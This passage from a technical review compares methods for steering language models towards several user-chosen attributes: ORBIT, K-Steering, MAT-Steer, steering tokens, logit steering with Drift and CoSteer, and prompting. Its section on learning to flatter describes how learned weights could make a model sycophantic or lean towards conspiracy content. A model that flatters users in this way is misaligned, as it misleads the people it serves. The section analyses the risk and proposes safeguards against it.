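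None of the experiments used weights estimated from a person's choices. Most steered towards every attribute at full strength, whereas a user like Ben may want a lot of technical detail and only a little humour. Adding vectors might work better for him than the results with two strong vectors suggest, though with seven attributes even weak vectors could add up to a strong one.

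## Methods that replace the plain sum

Before steering a model, a developer can find some of the reasons why added vectors fail. *ORBIT* (Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues, 2026) compared the lengths and angles of steering vectors in Llama-3.2-3B. Among personality traits such as empathy and humour, the longest vector was 2.8 times as long as the shortest at layer 7 but 1.4 times at layer 14, and different traits had the longest vector at different layers. Among conversational tones at layer 14, the vectors for concise and expert pointed partly in opposite directions (cosine similarity −0.45), while those for casual and empathetic partly overlapped (0.46).

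### How angles distort a user's weights

Suppose the concise and expert vectors both have length 1. We can draw concise as (1, 0) and expert as (−0.45, 0.89). We measure the push on an attribute by how far the activation moves along that attribute's vector.

If a user's weights are 1 for concise and 0.5 for expert, the software adds (1, 0) + 0.5 × (−0.45, 0.89) = (0.78, 0.45). This moves the activation 0.78 along the concise vector but only 0.05 along the expert one, so the user gets almost none of the expertise they asked for. With weights of 1 for casual and 0.5 for empathetic, the activation moves 1.23 along the casual vector and 0.96 along the empathetic one, so the user gets nearly twice the empathy they asked for.

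Unequal vector lengths can make this worse. If the expert vector were 2.8 times as long as the concise one, adding the two with equal coefficients would move the activation −0.26 along the concise vector, so asking for a concise expert answer would make the answer less concise.

The expert vector reduces conciseness by the same amount whether or not the concise vector is present, so the effects still add up and there is no interaction in the sense used earlier. A developer can therefore keep the sum and adjust the coefficients to correct for the angles between the vectors. In the first example, coefficients of 1.54 for concise and 1.19 for expert produce movements of 1 and 0.5. However, this makes the combined vector about 60% longer, and long vectors tend to make text incoherent.

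The correction also wrongly assumes that movement along a vector measures the attribute exactly. The vectors for honesty and dishonesty had a cosine of about −0.52, while exact measures of two opposites would have a cosine of −1. Subbiah and colleagues got incoherent text even from vectors they had made perpendicular.

In *Steering Without Breaking*, Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026) set each attribute's scale by its effect on the text instead of by its vector's length. They work with diffusion language models, which refine all the words of a text together over many steps. They steer towards each attribute alone to find the lowest strength that brings the attribute up to a set level. If sentiment needs three times the strength that topic needs, they multiply topic's coefficient by a third when combining the two. A user's weights could then multiply these calibrated strengths, so that a weight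 of 0.5 would mean something similar for every attribute.

### ORBIT: one rotation for all attributes

ORBIT turns the activation towards the wanted attributes instead of adding vectors to it. It works in five steps:

1. For each attribute, compute the usual steering vector and a second direction, which captures the largest remaining variation between the contrasting examples. Together they define a plane.
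2. Merge the planes of all the chosen attributes into one shared subspace. For two attributes, it has at most four dimensions, out of the thousands in the activation.
3. At each token, measure how far the activation points along each attribute's vector. If it already points the right way, set that attribute's gate to zero. Otherwise, set the gate to the size of the shortfall.
4. Multiply each attribute's vector, scaled to length 1, by its gate and add the results. The direction of this total is the target.
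5. Rotate the part of the activation that lies in the shared subspace until it points at the target, keeping its length the same. Leave the rest of the activation unchanged.

Step 4 still contains a weighted sum, but the weights come from the token's activation, not from the user.

This example uses the same concise and expert vectors as before but ignores the second directions. If the part of the activation in the subspace is (−1, −2), it measures −1 on concise and −1.34 on expert. Both gates open, and the rotation moves that part to (0.71, 2.12), which improves both attributes, to 0.71 on concise and 1.57 on expert.

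The result is worse if the activation starts at (−1, 1), which is expert but not concise. Only the concise gate opens, so according to the published pseudocode the activation rotates to (1.41, 0), and its expert measurement falls from 1.34 to −0.64. ORBIT acts twice in every layer, so a later rotation can restore the expert measurement, but correcting one attribute can undo another when their vectors are opposed.

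Rotation can have little effect if the activation contains hardly any of the attribute, so Ghasemi and colleagues add an optional "boost" after the rotation. For each attribute, they project the average difference between positive and negative examples onto the attribute's plane, multiply it by the gate and add it to the activation. The projection changes nothing, because the plane already contains that difference. The boost is therefore ordinary vector addition with a gate, and it doesn't keep the activation's length fixed.

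The standard boost also seems to account for about four-fifths of ORBIT's improvement. On pairs of traits in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the average trait score was 2.13 out of 10 without steering (plain addition with a coefficient of zero), 2.43 with rotation alone, and 3.51 with rotation and the boost. The gates, or steering at every layer, may therefore matter more than the rotation.

### Measuring balanced gains

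An average score can hide a drop in one attribute when another improves. Ghasemi and colleagues therefore define a "geometric gain", whose size is the geometric mean of the absolute changes in the attributes' scores. The gain is positive if every attribute improved and negative otherwise. For example, changes of +4 and +1 give a gain of +2, while +4 and −1 give −2.

Oddly, a larger improvement in one attribute can lower the measured gain. If one attribute falls by 1, raising the other by 9 instead of 4 changes the gain from −2 to −3.

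The table shows the results for Llama-3.2-3B with five tones: expert, empathetic, cautious, casual and concise. GPT-4o-mini rated the answers from 0 to 10 on each tone.

| Tones steered at once | Unsteered score | Plain addition: score | ORBIT: score | Plain addition: gain | ORBIT: gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.80 | 5.75 | 6.11 | +2.52 | +2.76 |
| 2 | 5.06 | 5.72 | 5.94 | +0.44 | +0.81 |
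| 3 | 5.22 | 5.49 | 5.79 | −0.13 | +0.02 |

ORBIT does better than the other method throughout, but its results still decline as tones are added. With three tones, the score for the worst-performing tone fell by an average of 0.99 points under both methods. The gains are also imprecise enough that +0.02 is effectively zero. With one tone, the geometric gain should equal the change in score, but ORBIT's gain is 2.76 and its score rose by only 2.31, so the columns must use different averages.

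ORBIT raised the scores for the opposed pair only slightly, from 5.75 to 6.38 for concise and from 7.50 to 7.69 for expert. All the published tone scores for this pair are multiples of 1/16, which suggests that the test used only 16 answers.

ORBIT had a much larger lead on personality traits. With three traits at once on the same model, it gained +0.99, compared with +0.11 for plain addition. The traits were deception, evil, humour, empathy and sycophancy. Few users would ask for most of these, so the results for tones are a better guide to personalisation.

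### K-Steering: following a classifier's gradient

A steering vector pushes every activation in the same direction. Oozeer, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Steering*, let the direction depend on the activation. They train a small neural network to recognise which attribute an answer shows from the model's activations at one layer. To steer, they compute the gradient of its scores, which is the direction in which the scores rise fastest, and move the activation a short way along it:

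h′ = h + α · ∇(average score of wanted attributes − average score of unwanted ones)

Suppose the network's score for humour were xy, where x and y are two numbers in the activation. The gradient is (y, x), so an activation of (1, 2) moves in the direction (2, 1) and an activation of (−1, −2) moves in the opposite direction, which no single vector could achieve.

K-Steering still resembles a sum. With one step, it adds up a separate push for each attribute, because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients. Taking several steps allows more interaction between attributes, because each push then depends on where the last one moved the activation. Each training answer also shows only one tone or debate style, so the network isn't trained on answers that are, for example, both concise and empathetic.

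In their own tests, Oozeer and colleagues found that one step of K-Steering beat plain addition in nearly every setting. When they steered at all layers at once, there was no clear winner. Ghasemi and colleagues later tested K-Steering on the same model and the same kind of tones, with very different results:

| Tones steered at once | Oozeer and colleagues, change in probability: plain | K-Steering | Ghasemi and colleagues, geometric gain: plain | K-Steering |
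|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.17 | +2.52 | +1.24 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.17 | +0.44 | −0.12 |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.07 | −0.13 | −0.06 |

In the rerun, K-Steering had a lower gain than plain addition in 16 of the 18 settings, which covered three models, two sets of attributes, and one to three attributes at a time.

Part of the explanation is probably how Oozeer and colleagues measured steering. They scored it with a second neural network that read the model's final-layer activations. This network had the same design and training as the one that supplied the gradients, but learned from separate data. A push that exploits a quirk of one network may therefore also raise the other's score without changing the text much. When they had a language model rate the text for 15 combinations on which the two methods differed greatly, its ratings matched the network's on which method was better in only 10.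 With three attributes, its ratings were higher for plain addition in three cases out of five.

The rerun may also have been unfair to K-Steering. Its network had 128 hidden units per layer instead of 256 and trained for 5 passes over the data instead of 30. Ghasemi and colleagues searched for steering strengths between 1 and 32, while the original search typically ran from 0.1 to 1,024. On Qwen, K-Steering left the average score for a single tone at 4.10, the same as without steering, and barely changed coherence. The search was supposed to find the largest strength that kept the text coherent, so it probably reached its limit of 32 before the steering had any effect.

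On Llama-3.2-3B, K-Steering lowered coherence from 90.4 to 83.6, a larger drop than plain addition caused, and raised the tone score less. The pushes were strong enough to disturb the text, so weakness can't explain these results. They didn't bring out the right tone, perhaps because the network was poorly trained.

A third team found that plain addition did slightly better overall. In *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates*, Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues (2026) steered nine models towards 126 combinations of a language and a behaviour, such as humorous answers in Polish. They tuned every method extensively and scored the answers out of 100 for showing both attributes and, in most cases, being relevant. Plain addition scored 49.6, ORBIT 48.2 and K-Steering 43.2. ORBIT beat plain addition by 77.9 to 70.6 when the target language was English,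 so its lower average may be due more to difficulty steering languages than to difficulty steering styles.

### Learned gates

ORBIT's gates follow a fixed rule. Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention*, train the gates instead, together with the vectors. In their method, MAT-Steer, the activation becomes

h′ = h + Σ g_i(h) · v_i, with g_i(h) = σ(w_i · h + b_i)

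Each gate g_i lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the current token. Training pulls the steered activations of bad examples towards those of good ones. It also penalises gates that open on examples that are already good, gates that open in large numbers at once, and vectors that aren't perpendicular to one another. After steering, the software restores the activation's original length.

On a test of truthfulness, MAT-Steer raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama from 49.9% to 61.9%. Accuracy fell by 4.6 points without the penalty on steering good examples, and by 3.9 without the penalty on opening many gates. It fell by 2.3 points without the penalty on angles, and by 2.1 without the length correction. So in this test, choosing when to steer improved accuracy more than correcting the geometry did.

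MAT-Steer performed poorly when competing researchers tested it. When Ghasemi and colleagues steered towards pairs of personality traits, it raised the average score only from 1.42 to 1.51, while plain addition reached 2.04 and ORBIT 3.08. In another of their tests, MAT-Steer made answers longer when it was supposed to make them more concise. As with K-Steering, the results in the method's own paper conflict with those from a competitor's rerun, so a ranking based on only one of them isn't reliable.

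Gurgurov and colleagues provide the clearest evidence on interaction, because they compare several ways of training the same kind of gate. They keep the steering vectors fixed and add them at every layer. Each attribute has a gate at each layer that computes its vector's coefficient from the current activation, and the coefficient is not limited to between 0 and 1.

| How the coefficients are set | Average score |
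|---|---|
| Constant coefficients | 49.6 |
| Gates trained separately | 64.8 |
| Second gate trained while the first is active | 78.3 |
| Both gates trained together | 82.5 |

Gates trained separately can adjust to the text, but each was trained only on activations that no other vector had changed. Training the gates together, with the same vectors and formula, adds 17.7 points. Most of that gain remains when only the second gate can adapt, which suggests that a large part of the problem is adjusting to the changes another attribute's vector makes to the activations.

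The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of interaction. Joint training also uses texts that show both attributes, so some of the gain may come from better examples. The plain baseline may be weak too, since it uses one coefficient at all layers, whereas Kang and colleagues gave each vector its own layer and strength. Every combination included a language, so we don't know whether joint training would help as much with two styles.

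### Trained composition tokens

In *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens*, Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026) move the combination to the model's input. They train an artificial token for each behaviour, such as answering in French or using 10 to 50 words. The model runs once with a written instruction and once with the token instead, and training adjusts the token until the two runs give similar probabilities. They then freeze these tokens and train one more, which goes between two behaviour tokens and means "and".

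Radevski and colleagues trained the "and" token on pairs drawn from 11 behaviours, then tested it on combinations that included at least one of four other behaviours. The table shows how often Qwen3-8B's answers satisfied every requirement.

| Method | Two behaviours | Three behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| Adding steering vectors | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Behaviour tokens side by side | 62.1% | 33.2% |
| Behaviour tokens joined by the ordinary word "and" | 66.4% | 47.1% |
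| Behaviour tokens joined by the trained token | 76.9% | 59.5% |
| Written instructions | 71.8% | 54.0% |

The trained "and" token seems to capture something general about combining requirements, because it helps with behaviours it never saw in training and with three behaviours at once. A developer who adds a behaviour has to train a token for it but can reuse the "and" token, which takes much less training than learning gates for every combination. The advantage over written instructions depends on the model, and on an 8-billion-parameter Llama the tokens did slightly worse than the instructions.

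The tokens' order also matters. With three behaviours, the best and worst orders differed by an average of 25.5 points, which couldn't happen with a sum. Radevski and colleagues tested 15 behaviours, all of them requirements that software can check: language, length, capitalisation and number of sentences. They did not test tone or style. Some of the requirements conflict in ways that no method could fully resolve. For example, German capitalises every noun, which clashes with the rules for capitalising a title.

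### Training data and graded weights

Methods that learn from text that combines attributes have the best evidence that they handle interactions between attributes, but they need the most training and offer the least control over how strongly each attribute is expressed.

| Method | Training | Weights it accepts as published |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaled vectors | None beyond the vectors, plus a test of several strengths for each attribute | Any number |
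| ORBIT | None, but up to 150 contrasting pairs for each tone | 1 or −1 |
| K-Steering | One network for the whole set of attributes | Lists of wanted and unwanted attributes |
| MAT-Steer | About 400 good and bad examples for each attribute | None |
| Jointly trained gates | A separate run for every combination | None |
| Composition tokens | 50,000 prompts for each behaviour, plus training on pairs | On or off |

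Training gates for every combination isn't practical for a system like Drift. There are 18.6 million ways to choose seven attributes from a library of 40, and each user may need a different seven.

Some methods could accept graded weights with small changes, but nobody has tested these changes. K-Steering could follow the gradient of Σ p_i × (score for attribute i), which would closely resemble Drift's weighted reward. ORBIT's pseudocode already includes a weight for each attribute, but applies it twice, in the gate and in the target, so weights of 0.8 and 0.3 would act like 0.64 and 0.09. Halving all the weights would not change the rotation, because only the target's direction matters.

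For gates that were trained together, the software could multiply each push by the user's weight. But the gates were trained with full-strength pushes, and halving one would change the activations that the others receive. Neither composition tokens nor EXACT's attributes have a weight that the user can adjust.

A more promising design might give the gates the user's weights as an extra input and train them on many random settings. One set of gates could then handle every combination and degree of attributes, though it still wouldn't help Chloe, whose taste for jokes no single weight can describe. Suitable training text would be hard to find, because each example would have to show its attributes to the right degree, such as a lot of technical detail with only a little humour.

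## Cost, side effects and use in products, compared with prompting

A developer who knows that Ben wants technical answers with a little humour could steer the model's logits or activations, or just write "be technical, with a little humour" in the system prompt. The prompt is easier, so steering is worth the trouble only if it does something a prompt can't, or does the same thing better.

### What Drift costs to run

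A language model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it generates, so a model with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 billion operations. With seven attributes, Drift also runs a 1-billion-parameter model eight times for each token, which adds another 16 billion operations and roughly doubles the total. The total nearly triples with the other pair that Kim and colleagues tested, a 9-billion-parameter Gemma and a 2-billion-parameter one. If the large model had 70 billion parameters and the small one still had 1 billion, the increase would be about 11%.

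The delay can grow less than the arithmetic, because all nine runs depend only on the text so far and a server can do them at the same time. Best-of-10 takes between five and six times as much arithmetic as Drift, because it generates and scores ten full answers. But Drift needs extra memory for the small model and for a separate record of the conversation under each of the eight prompts.

Naming the attributes in the prompt adds almost no computation, because the large model only processes a few extra words and then generates as usual. Adding a steering vector also takes little computation, at a few thousand additions per token.

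### Keeping personal data on the user's device

Many developers can't use Drift because it needs the large model's logits for the whole vocabulary at every step, and the developer's software has to choose each token. A company that runs its own model can meet these requirements, but a developer who receives only finished text from a provider can't. Activation steering requires even deeper access to the model, which is why Subbiah and colleagues could test only open models.

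*CoSteer* (2025) describes a system in which a cloud provider shares its logits so that personal data can stay on the user's device. For each token:

1. The cloud model reads the user's question and the answer so far, and sends its logits to the device.
2. A small model on the device runs twice, once with the user's profile and past writing and once without.
3. The device adds a multiple of the difference between the small model's two sets of logits to the cloud's logits, chooses a token, and sends back only that token.

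This is Drift's rule with a single attribute, except that personal text replaces the attribute prompt. A phone could store a weight vector and apply Drift in the same way, but would have to run the small model eight times per token instead of twice.

The results depend on how capable the small model is. In one test, the systems wrote emails, invitations and similar texts for invented people, and GPT-4o rated the texts out of 10 for how personal they were. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 7.63 without the person's profile, 8.50 when a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the device steered it, and 8.60 when it read the profile itself. But when a 0.6-billion-parameter model steered a 32-billion-parameter one towards more creative, concise, verbose or uplifting text, the scores barely changed.

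Steering also slowed generation from 23.9 tokens per second to 9.4, partly because data is sent back and forth and partly because the adjustment in step 3 is repeated twenty times. The repetition looks unnecessary, because in the published formula each round only changes the number that multiplies the small model's difference. With the default settings, that number is 0.48 after one round and 1.78 after twenty, so a single addition with a strength of 1.78 should give exactly the same probabilities. A single-step version ran faster, at 13.7 tokens per second, but scored a little lower on most measures, perhaps only because it used a different strength.

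Another version stops steering once the cloud model's confidence has been high for several tokens in a row, and reaches 20.7 tokens per second. Stopping early might work less well for style, since a long answer could start in the user's preferred tone and then lose it.

Sending the logits may be a bigger obstacle than these speeds suggest. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so at two bytes per logit, a 500-token answer would require downloading about 128 megabytes, unless the provider compressed the logits or sent only those for the most likely tokens.

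The privacy protection is also partial. The provider never receives the profile, but it sees the question and every token of the answer. If the small model uses the profile to mention the user's wedding anniversary in an invitation, the provider learns about it. *CoSteer* suggests that the device could filter out personal details before sending tokens. Even then, the provider could probably work out some of the user's tastes by comparing the chosen tokens with its own logits over many answers.

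*CoSteer* also offers two ways to combine models that don't share a tokenizer. The simpler one considers only tokens that both models have, which can leave few options if the vocabularies differ a lot. The other converts each model's token probabilities into probabilities for the next byte, the unit in which computers store text, and combines those. When a Qwen model steered a Llama model, both methods brought generated abstracts closer to the real authors' versions, but moved the text further away on a task of writing about a given topic.

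### How well prompting works

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared prompting with many kinds of steering on two Gemma models. For each layer tested, they took 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and tried to make the model include each one in its answers to unrelated requests. A language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for showing the concept, following the request and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three.

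On average, prompting scored 0.894. The ordinary steering vector scored 0.239, even though Wu and colleagues chose its strength separately for each concept. Their trained vector scored 0.543.

One reason may be that an ordinary steering vector, which pushes equally hard at every token, imitates a prompt poorly. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) compared a model's activations with and without a steering prompt and found that the prompt changes them strongly at some tokens and barely at others. They therefore trained a vector for each layer, together with a small function that sets its strength at each token, to reproduce the activations that the prompt causes. The table shows their *AxBench* scores at one layer setting per model, alongside those of Wu and colleagues.

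| Method | Gemma 2B | Gemma 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| Ordinary steering vector | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| Trained vector from *AxBench* | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| Vectors trained to imitate prompting, all layers | 0.871 | 1.120 |

Steering can beat prompting, but in this comparison it did so only after training on 72 examples per concept. On the smaller model, the gain also came with noticeably less relevant answers.

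Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, partly rebut another *AxBench* result, that sparse autoencoders did worse than ordinary vectors. Sparse autoencoders split activations into many candidate directions without labelled examples. Jørgensen and Hansen show that when these directions are better selected and labelled, sparse autoencoders perform almost as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes relatively little compute. But LoRA averaged only 0.615 in *AxBench*, so prompting still scores higher.

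The *AxBench* concepts are mostly things to mention, and results might differ for writing styles. Gurgurov and colleagues provide some evidence on style. Averaged over nine models, prompting for humour scored 83.9 out of 100, while a steering vector scored 61.5. The two methods were almost equal for a formal tone (99.2 for prompting and 98.2 for the vector), and the vector did slightly better for an informal one (48.1 against 41.5).

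These comparisons all involve activations. The closest test for logits is in *CoSteer*, where a reward model scored answers meant to be creative, verbose, concise or uplifting. Writing the preference into the large model's prompt beat steering its logits in 15 of 20 comparisons, including all five for conciseness. The steering signal came from a smaller model, a disadvantage which Drift shares. Yu and colleagues also found that naming attributes in the prompt predicted people's choices better than Drift did, although repeated prompts in their data may explain part of the gap.

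A developer can also combine prompting with steering. Another of Heyman and Vandeputte's tests measured whether models followed formatting instructions. On a 9-billion-parameter Gemma, a written instruction alone worked 86% of the time, and adding a trained steering vector raised this to 93% with almost no loss of coherence. On a 7-billion-parameter Mistral, adding a vector raised the success rate from 62% to 86% but lowered the coherence score from 82 to 76.

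### What numbers add to words

The clearest advantage of a numerical weight over a prompt is that it can be adjusted in small steps. With prompting, a user who asks for "a little humour" and finds the result too funny can only try another phrase. A developer could write "humour: 3 out of 10" in the prompt, but the model may not treat 3 and 4 differently.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation*, built a system that turns phrases in a user's prompt into controls. The word "funny", for example, becomes a slider, and moving it changes the probabilities of the next tokens. They report that this gives stronger and better-calibrated control than putting a rating scale in the prompt. In a 12-person study, participants came closer to a target style with the controls than with ordinary prompting. The system computes a separate change in probability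 for each control, so it can also highlight the words that each slider affected, which isn't possible with a plain prompt.

In *Steerable Chatbots*, Bo, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested a similar idea at Google using activations. One number, from −100 for budget to +100 for luxury, changes which restaurants a chatbot recommends. They tried three ways to set the number: the user moves a slider or picks between sample answers before the conversation, or the software infers it from the user's reactions. In a study with 14 people who started with no history, the steered chatbots showed potential to match preferences better than prompting alone. Participants differed in how much control they wanted and how long a setting should last.

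Bo and colleagues steered only one preference at a time because too much steering makes the model unstable. This avoids the problem of adding several steering vectors together, but it also means the study doesn't test a full vector of preference weights. They also see steering as a complement to prompts. For example, if a user on a low income asks for a restaurant to treat themselves, a stored preference for budget options could keep the suggestions affordable without the user having to mention money.

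*DimSteer* (2026) applies sliders to writing. Some sliders come from the main ways the model's activations vary for the user's prompt, and users can add others by naming an attribute. The software scales every steering vector to length 1, then multiplies the combined vector by the length of the current activation. A given slider setting therefore always shifts the activation by the same proportion of its length, although the effect on the text can still vary. How many people can use several sliders well is also an open question, since *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both* (2026) notes that most work on fine control adjusts a single attribute.

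A developer can tell the model to "avoid proverbs" in a prompt, but a negative weight, such as −0.3, discourages them without banning them. The developer also doesn't need to describe the opposite of each attribute, which helps with attributes such as "old-fashioned English", where the opposite isn't obvious.

The ability to learn preferences that users haven't stated is a weaker argument for using numerical weights instead of a prompt. Drift can learn such preferences, but so can EXACT, which turns past choices into words in a prompt. A developer could also estimate Drift's weights and translate them into a prompt such as "be very concise and slightly humorous". Kim and colleagues didn't test this baseline, which would show how much Drift's extra computation during decoding achieves.

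### Side effects on the text

Steering makes the model less certain about the next token. Kim and colleagues measured this with entropy, which is zero bits when one token is certain and one bit when two tokens are equally likely. Drift raised the average from 0.27 to 0.63 bits. If there were only two candidate tokens, their probabilities would change from 95% and 5% to 84% and 16%.

Kim and colleagues point out that this makes the text more diverse but may also make unreliable tokens more likely. They recommend top-p sampling, which keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to a chosen total, which they set to 0.9, and discards the rest. Top-p sampling can limit the problem but not remove it. In the two-token example, it discards the second token before steering because the first has 95% of the probability. After steering, the first has only 84%, so the second stays in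 and the software picks it 16% of the time.

Higher entropy can be harmless, since there are many good ways to phrase a sentence. But a style prompt can also shift the small model's preferences between facts. Suppose the large model gives "Canberra" a probability of 95% as the capital of Australia and "Sydney" 5%. If the attribute prompts shift the small model slightly towards "Sydney", and Drift's coefficients turn that shift into an increase of 1 in the logit of "Sydney" relative to "Canberra", the chance of the wrong answer rises from 5% to 13%.

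Kim and colleagues tested whether steered answers suited the user, but not how often those answers contained factual errors or whether the model still refused harmful requests. A developer could check both by repeating the same factual questions and harmful requests with many different weight vectors. Strong steering may also make answers worse. In *AxBench*, answers followed the request less well as the strength increased, under every steering method that Wu and colleagues tested. In *CoSteer*, five doctoral students rated steered product reviews as more personal (3.8 out of 5, up from 3.4) but lower in overall quality (3.9, down from 4.15). They rated only ten texts of each kind, so the drop in quality is uncertain.

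### Learning to flatter

Drift's calculation allows the weights for "sycophant" and "conspiracy" to become positive. People may choose an answer because it agrees with them, and if someone does this often, "sycophant" gets a positive weight. A weight of 0.4 with β at 0.5 gives a coefficient of 0.8, which is close to the full effect of telling the small model to be a sycophant. If the software then learns from the user's choices between steered answers, the flattery could reinforce itself.

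One participant preferred an answer that was more open to conspiracy theories about hidden UFO sightings. That choice may reflect curiosity, but Drift would use it to adjust every later answer, including answers about vaccines.

Kim and colleagues propose two safeguards. Because each weight belongs to a named attribute, a developer can see which harmful attributes a user's choices have activated and block them before generation. The developer can also check finished answers with a safety classifier, such as Llama Guard or ShieldGemma, and reject any that are unsafe.

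Blocking an attribute only requires setting its weight to zero, but overlap between attributes makes this less effective. Someone who likes flattery will probably also get positive weights for "respectful", "modest" and "empathetic", which are harmless in themselves but may bring some of the flattery back. The classifiers may not help much either, because developers designed them to detect harmful content, which wouldn't normally include excessive praise for a bad business plan. A fixed negative weight on "sycophant" might work better than a zero, though Kim and colleagues didn't test this.

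### The weight vector as a personal profile

Many of Drift's attributes describe a person more than a writing style. They include collectivist, individualistic, hedonist, pessimistic, meritocratic and eco-friendly, as well as Western and Eastern cultures. A user who has only compared answers about cooking and history may not realise that the software stores an estimate of their values.

The estimate may also be wrong. Drift rescales everyone's weights to the same length, so someone reading the profile can't tell a strong preference from noise. Kim and colleagues see an advantage in letting developers track changes in a user's preferences in real time, but an employer or advertiser could use the same record to see when someone became more pessimistic.

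Readable weights have privacy benefits. Users can inspect them, correct them or delete the ones they don't want, which is much harder with an adapter or LoRe's unnamed dimensions. Forty weights also reveal less than the conversations they came from, and they easily fit on a phone. The developer could delete the conversations after computing the weights, or compute the weights on the phone. Putting the attributes in a prompt for a cloud model gives the provider a similar profile in words.

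### Settings in existing products

The main chatbots let users adjust tone and style, though not with a long list of weights. In November 2024, Anthropic added formal, concise and explanatory styles to Claude and let users create a custom style from a sample of writing. That same month, Google let Gemini users save written preferences for later conversations. OpenAI gave ChatGPT a choice of personalities in 2025, and that December it added separate settings for traits such as warmth, enthusiasm and emoji use, each with the options more, less and default.

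To the user, the ChatGPT settings resemble a short weight vector whose entries can only be +1, −1 or 0. The menu doesn't show how they work, because choosing "more" warmth could add a sentence to the system prompt, shift the logits or add a steering vector.
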